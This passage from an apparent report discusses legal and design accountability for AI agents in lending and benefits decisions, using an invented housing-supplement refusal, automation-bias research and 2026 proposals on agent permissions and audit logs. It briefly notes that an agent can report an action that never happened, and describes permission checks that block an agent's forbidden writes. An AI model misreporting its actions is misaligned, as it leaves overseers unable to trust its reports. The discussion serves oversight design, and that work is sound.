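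The €600 is the hardest part to recover. The Product Liability Directive excludes it as a purely financial loss, and the AI Act provides no compensation. The GDPR allows a claim for damage caused by a breach of its rules, but using an outdated lending limit is not obviously such a breach. Jonas would probably have to rely on national contract or tort law, which varies by country. Lenders are also usually free to refuse a loan.

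Jonas's best argument would resemble Moffatt's. The bank wrongly told him that he did not meet its lending rules, and he took a more expensive loan because he believed it. The Canadian ruling doesn't bind a European court, but it is hard to dispute its central point that a company is responsible for the information its own system gives customers. The bank would reply that it took reasonable care by hiring a specialist supplier, a defence that the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not consider. Jonas could answer that the bank knew its limit had changed and could have found the error with one test case.

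If the bank has to pay, it can try to recover the money from the supplier under their contract, subject to any cap on damages. Jonas is not a party to that contract and may never see it. Like the averaging rule in Robodebt, the outdated limit also affected other people, in this case every applicant whose repayments fell between 30% and 35% of income. Few of them would sue over a few hundred euros each, but the bank could identify them from its logs, and a regulator could order it to reconsider their applications.

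## How the design of a tool affects who can be held accountable

The law may entitle Jonas to know which limit the bank's tool applied, but if the tool returns only "not affordable", the bank cannot easily tell him. The people who design a tool therefore partly determine who can find out what went wrong and who is held accountable for it.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for people to suffer harm without anyone answering for it. She started from the idea that someone deserves blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault, and described four ways computer systems can obscure both conditions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her argument to machine learning.

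The first barrier is the problem of many hands. No single person makes every decision in a large software project, and each team's code depends on code and hardware from elsewhere. A language-model agent adds a model that another company trained for general use.

The second is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard. Cooper and colleagues note that better testing can turn an excusable error into a negligent one. If a benefits office can find an outdated income limit by running twenty test households each morning, it can hardly call that limit an unavoidable bug. Developers can also find new excuses in machine learning. If a skin-cancer detector is 94% accurate, they can describe any missed tumour as part of the expected 6%, even though people decided that a 6% error rate was good enough.

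The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Air Canada came close to this when it argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt.

The fourth barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong rights over their software but disclaim responsibility for its effects. SCHUFA's trade secrets are an example of such rights, and Doctronic's terms of service of such a disclaimer.

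Cooper and colleagues recommend auditing each stage of development instead of only the finished system. They also favour strict liability, a duty to compensate without proof of fault, for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Strict liability would help when so many people are involved that fault is impossible to trace, but the injured person still has to know that a system harmed them.

### The moral crumple zone

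Blame can also fall on a human operator who barely controlled the automated system that failed, as Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Elish compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on misleading information, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the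 pipe that set off the accident.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Most of the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could have learned of the fault only if a patient reported pain, and investigators had months to find the cause before the press reported it.

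The two cases suggest that people are most exposed to unfair blame when they get some sign of trouble but lack the information or authority to deal with it. A caseworker who signs an agent's decisions can easily end up in this position. Elish studied public perceptions of accidents, not legal liability or office discipline, so her cases show how such blame can arise but not how often caseworkers receive it.

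### One wrongful refusal with two tools

In an invented example, a public office pays a housing supplement of £180 a month to households whose counted income is no more than £1,800. Counted income is take-home pay minus up to £400 of childcare costs. Farah takes home £2,050 and pays a nursery £350, so her counted income is £1,700 and she qualifies.

An agent reads Farah's application, calls an eligibility tool from an outside supplier and drafts a decision for a caseworker, Daniel, to sign. Farah gave her childcare costs in a covering letter instead of on the form. The agent overlooks the letter and leaves the childcare costs field blank. The tool counts the blank as zero, compares £2,050 with £1,800 and refuses her.

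Suppose the office could have bought either of two tools. One returns only the word "ineligible". The other returns a full record:

| Field | What the tool returns |
|---|---|
| Result | Ineligible |
| Rule version | 7, in force since 1 April 2026 |
| Clause applied | 4(2), counted income above £1,800 |
| Facts used | Take-home pay of £2,050, from the June payslip |
| Facts missing | Childcare costs, counted as £0 |
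| Rule's owner | Head of housing support, with a contact address |

Both tools make the same mistake, but they leave people in very different positions afterwards:

| Person | What they can establish from "ineligible" | What they can establish from the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Farah | The office refused her | The office counted no childcare costs, so she should send the nursery's invoices |
| Daniel | The agent's draft matches the tool's result | A fact is missing that might change the result |
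| An auditor | How many households the tool refused | Which other refusals had the same gap |
| The supplier | What its current code returns for figures that someone sends it | How version 7 handled Farah's figures, including the blank |

The deduction cannot exceed £400, so the blank could have caused a wrongful refusal only for households with take-home pay above £1,800 and up to £2,200. The auditor can narrow the search further to these households, and the office can write to them without reopening every case.

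The record also lets people divide responsibility. The office has to answer for an agent that overlooked a letter. The rule's owner can find out whether the office asked for blanks to count as zero or the supplier chose this on its own. Daniel could see the gap when he signed the refusal, so a manager could fairly ask him why he signed it.

That question is fair only if Daniel had time to read the record and authority to hold the case. If the office buys the better tool but still expects him to sign forty decisions an hour, the full record makes him easier to blame without making him much more likely to catch the mistake. He may then serve as a crumple zone, taking the blame for errors he had little chance to prevent.

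Some errors would remain hidden even with the full record. If the agent had entered Farah's pay as £2,500, that figure would appear among the facts used, and only someone who compared it with her payslip would notice the mistake. If a programmer had coded clause 4(2) wrongly, the right clause would still appear in the record, so an auditor would have to test the code against the legislation.

### What the designer can build in

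The reasons in the tool's record should come from the branch of code that ran, not from the language model, whose explanation would be a guess. The harness should also attach the record to Farah's letter unchanged, since a model might shorten it to "your income is too high" and leave out that the childcare costs were missing.

A version number is useful only if the supplier keeps the old version. When Farah appeals in November, the supplier needs to run the rule that applied to her in July, with the same inputs. The office also needs a log of what the agent requested, what the tool returned and what changed as a result. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) checks what changed by reading the stored records directly, because an agent can report an action that never happened.

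Narrow permissions make the log easier to interpret. In an example from Lo and colleagues, one agent coordinates incoming invoices and another enters them in a register. When a scripted test made the coordinator try to write to the register, the software blocked the call and the register stayed empty. Similarly, the housing office could let its agent call the eligibility tool and draft letters, but allow only Daniel's account to issue a refusal. If a refusal went out without his approval, the office would know that its access controls had failed.

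The most useful change for Farah would be a third possible result, "undetermined". The tool can calculate counted income twice, once with no childcare costs and once with the maximum deduction:

| Take-home pay | Counted income with £400 deducted | Counted income with nothing deducted | Result when childcare costs are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,700 | £1,300 | £1,700 | Eligible |
| £2,050 (Farah) | £1,650 | £2,050 | Undetermined |
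| £2,500 | £2,100 | £2,500 | Ineligible |

The missing figure matters only in Farah's case, so the office can ask her for it and decide the other two cases immediately. Checking the two extremes is enough here because a larger deduction can only lower counted income. A rule with several exceptions may need more checks. "Undetermined" results also create work for staff, and an office under pressure might be tempted to count blanks as zero again.

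Reviewers need a practical way to override a tool's result. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of design questions based on the EU AI Act, asks whether reviewers can correct an output outside a list of predefined exceptions, and how the system logs a reversal. Even when reviewers have the right to override a result, their working conditions can discourage them from using it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a decision-support tool whose entry in a public register gives caseworkers the final say. A participant in the study pointed out that the entry did not describe the caseworkers' working conditions. Caseworkers might be short of time, and might have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff whenever they departed from Avola's recommendation, which would give them a strong reason to agree with it.

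Finally, the rule needs a named owner with the power to change it. A helpdesk that can only rerun the tool would confirm Farah's refusal every time. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, advises organisations to record who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It notes that a public body may do both the justifying and the scrutinising. The housing office would then be judging its own rule, and Farah would need an ombudsman or a court for an independent answer.

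### When reviewers defer to a recommendation

In experiments, people do not always accept a computer's recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on judges and algorithms, describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. This figure understates the algorithm's influence if many participants already agreed with it. The paper also cites several studies in which people frequently overrode AI recommendations.

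It describes another experiment, by Green and Chen in 2019, in which people who received an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not. But they were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. The participants evidently rejected some good advice, accepted some bad advice, or both.

Wrong advice can lead even experts to make worse decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. It also cites a 1999 aviation experiment in which people cross-checked less when they had an automated aid, and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves.

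How a system presents its result also seems to matter. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When a system later gave wrong guidance, those who relied on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the effect holds for caseworkers, a tool that returns only "ineligible" would be especially risky after months of correct results.

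More explanation doesn't necessarily help. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to check them. "Childcare costs, counted as £0" meets the first condition because Daniel can read it in a second and look for the missing figure, but four pages of legislation would not. The second condition depends on how the office treats people who stop to check.

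*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several ways to improve review:

- have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation
- show a range instead of a single figure
- require a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing
- keep the workload low enough for people to think
- audit a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed

Requiring reasons for agreement would remove the imbalance the participant described with Avola. An independent first judgement is probably the strongest safeguard on the list, but it takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save. An office could require it for a random sample of cases and use the results to estimate how often reviewers miss errors in the rest.

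Managers can also monitor how often each reviewer disagrees with the tool. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that an official who never overrides the system, or approves cases faster than anyone could read them, is probably not exercising real oversight. Speed is the better sign, because if the tool is right 99% of the time, even a perfect reviewer has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of finding nothing to override in 200 cases. A manager could instead plant a few cases with known errors and see whether the reviewer finds them. This would also test for the loss of vigilance that Spatola describes.

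### Is human review worth having?

Reviewing a tool's decisions can raise or lower the number of errors. Suppose a tool gets 30 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of these but wrongly changes 1% of the 970 correct ones. The total falls only to about 25, because 15 of the original errors remain and the reviewer adds about 10 new ones. If the reviewer wrongly changed 2% of the correct decisions, the total would rise to about 34.

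In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) objects more broadly to relying on a person at the end of the process when the designers have already fixed the goals, data and trade-offs. He calls this the "oversight fallacy". A reviewer may approve thousands of outputs without seeing those choices. Robodebt supports his argument, since a clerk who checked the averaging calculation would have found the arithmetic correct. In Farah's case, the equivalent design choice was to count a blank as zero. Santoro therefore wants governments to set limits before deployment, including what a system may optimise, which data it may use and when a person must step in.

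Review also cannot help with cases that never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* makes this point about oversight in general, though its experiment did not test how well reviewers perform. If the housing office sent Daniel only the cases that the agent marked as doubtful, the one-word tool would give the agent no reason to mark Farah's.

But people who set limits in advance cannot anticipate every applicant. Daniel can open Farah's letter, telephone her or accept evidence that the form has no field for. In Utah, reviewing physicians wanted more information in about 9% of the renewals that Doctronic's system recommended. Green and Chen's participants did better with advice than without it, so an office that now relies only on people could gain from adding advice. An applicant can also try to persuade a reviewer who has real authority, which matters most when her circumstances are unusual.

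Human review is worthwhile when the reviewer has evidence that the tool lacks, but it is a poor way to catch a fault in the rule itself.

### Four proposals for assigning responsibility

Four publications from 2026 are intended to make agents' actions easier to account for. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) gives the most practical advice. The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, published it for people who build agents for non-experts, such as a state agency whose chatbot helps residents apply for benefits. The playbook's four principles are a clear purpose with measures of success; oversight and ownership; reducing known risks; and an accessible audit trail.

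The playbook describes its recommendations as goals that small teams may not fully meet. Such teams should document what they have left out and why, and plan how to close the gaps. These records would help an auditor ask why the office accepted a tool that returned no reasons. But the playbook is voluntary, so it does not require the office to answer.

Lo and colleagues propose building responsibility into the program that runs the agent. Each agent has a stated task, a list of tools it may use and a list of callers that may use it. Before any tool runs, the software applies a test that amounts to this:

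```
allowed = all_permission_checks_pass
          and (not approval_needed or approval_given)
          and run_is_active
          and tool_calls_used < tool_call_limit
```

An action must pass every part of the test, so a person's approval cannot make up for a missing permission. In one scripted trial, a person approved an action, but the software blocked it because the tool lacked permission to write to the record. The team proves mathematically that no output from the language model can get around the test, provided that the checks are correct and every action passes through them.

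The team also ran seven business tasks with seven models and five ways of building the agent, two of which used Touba, a programming language based on the proposal. Of the 1,225 runs, 67 failed. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon completed every run with every method, so the tasks were too easy to show differences between the methods for the strongest models. Touba's permission checks blocked no actions in these runs, so the evidence that they stop forbidden actions comes from the scripted tests, not from mistakes by live models.

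Five of the failures are particularly relevant to accountability. GPT-4o mini got approval for a purchase and then placed the order, as the rules allowed, but the recorded values did not meet the customer's conditions. Farah's refusal is similar. The agent was allowed to call the eligibility tool and draft a refusal, and Daniel approved it, so every check would pass. Lo and colleagues treat the correctness of a decision as a separate matter and leave legal accountability to the organisation.

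Cranefield and Oren focus on what happens after a failure, and want agents to give and request accounts themselves. They draw on a three-phase division of accountability. In Farah's case, the agent could supply its record in the information phase and answer follow-up questions in the debating phase, such as whether it had opened her letter. In the judgement phase, someone decides what should follow. To prepare for this, the agent has to decide beforehand what information to keep.

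This could make appeals faster, especially if the agent can request a full account from the eligibility tool. The judgement phase is the weak point. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to work harder on goals for which it may face sanctions, but it is unclear what would count as a sanction for a language model. The office can withdraw the model's permissions or change its instructions, which may prevent another error, but Farah still needs the office to pay the £180 a month.

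### Is an agent responsible for the tool results it accepts?

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, gives the most definite answer to who is responsible when a tool is wrong. He reasons from Promise Theory, which treats people, programs and organisations as independent parties that can make promises only about their own behaviour. He argues that the party receiving a service therefore decides whether to accept it and is responsible for that choice. He calls this the Downstream Principle.

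An agent is downstream of its tools because it receives their results. Burgess argues that the agent is therefore responsible for rejecting false ones. The tool's provider is usually answerable only for serious bugs, because its terms and conditions limit its responsibility. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. On this view, the housing office could not excuse Farah's refusal by blaming its supplier.

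That part of the argument is attractive because it gives Farah one party to pursue, much as the tribunal did for Moffatt, and gives the office a reason to choose its tools carefully. But an agent can reject a false result only if it can recognise it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, no model explicitly identified the planted wrong value in more than 34% of runs, so a duty to reject every false result would often be impossible to meet.

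Burgess offers a partial answer. He uses "agent" to mean the program around the language model, or harness. Its owner can add checks that the model could not perform alone, such as the consistency check in Dip and colleagues' harness. Burgess also suggests that the receiving party can protect itself by using more than one provider. Both points support holding a deployer responsible for faults that a reasonable check would have caught.

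They don't justify holding it responsible for everything else. A benefits office may have only one eligibility tool, and two tools that copied the same outdated table would give matching results. A consistency check would also pass the outdated limit. The supplier, not the office, knows whether it entered this year's figures. If the supplier's terms put the risk of outdated figures on the office, this is again Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, ownership without liability. The EU's new product liability rules partly depart from this approach for physical injuries, since they can make the supplier of a defective component liable alongside the main manufacturer.

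Burgess expects that complicated cases will usually end in a compromise between several parties, and that negligence could change how they divide responsibility. He also suggests that society might eventually hold an advanced agent responsible, as it does a person who grows up. But until an agent can pay compensation or change a policy, holding it responsible would give institutions a new scapegoat.

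It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party could have known. With the full record, the housing office could see that the tool had counted missing childcare costs as zero, so it should answer for accepting the result. With the one-word tool, the office could have found the problem only by testing the tool before using it or by working through Farah's case by hand. It would still owe her the supplement, but it would have a much stronger claim against a supplier that had neither reported the missing costs nor documented how the tool treats a blank.
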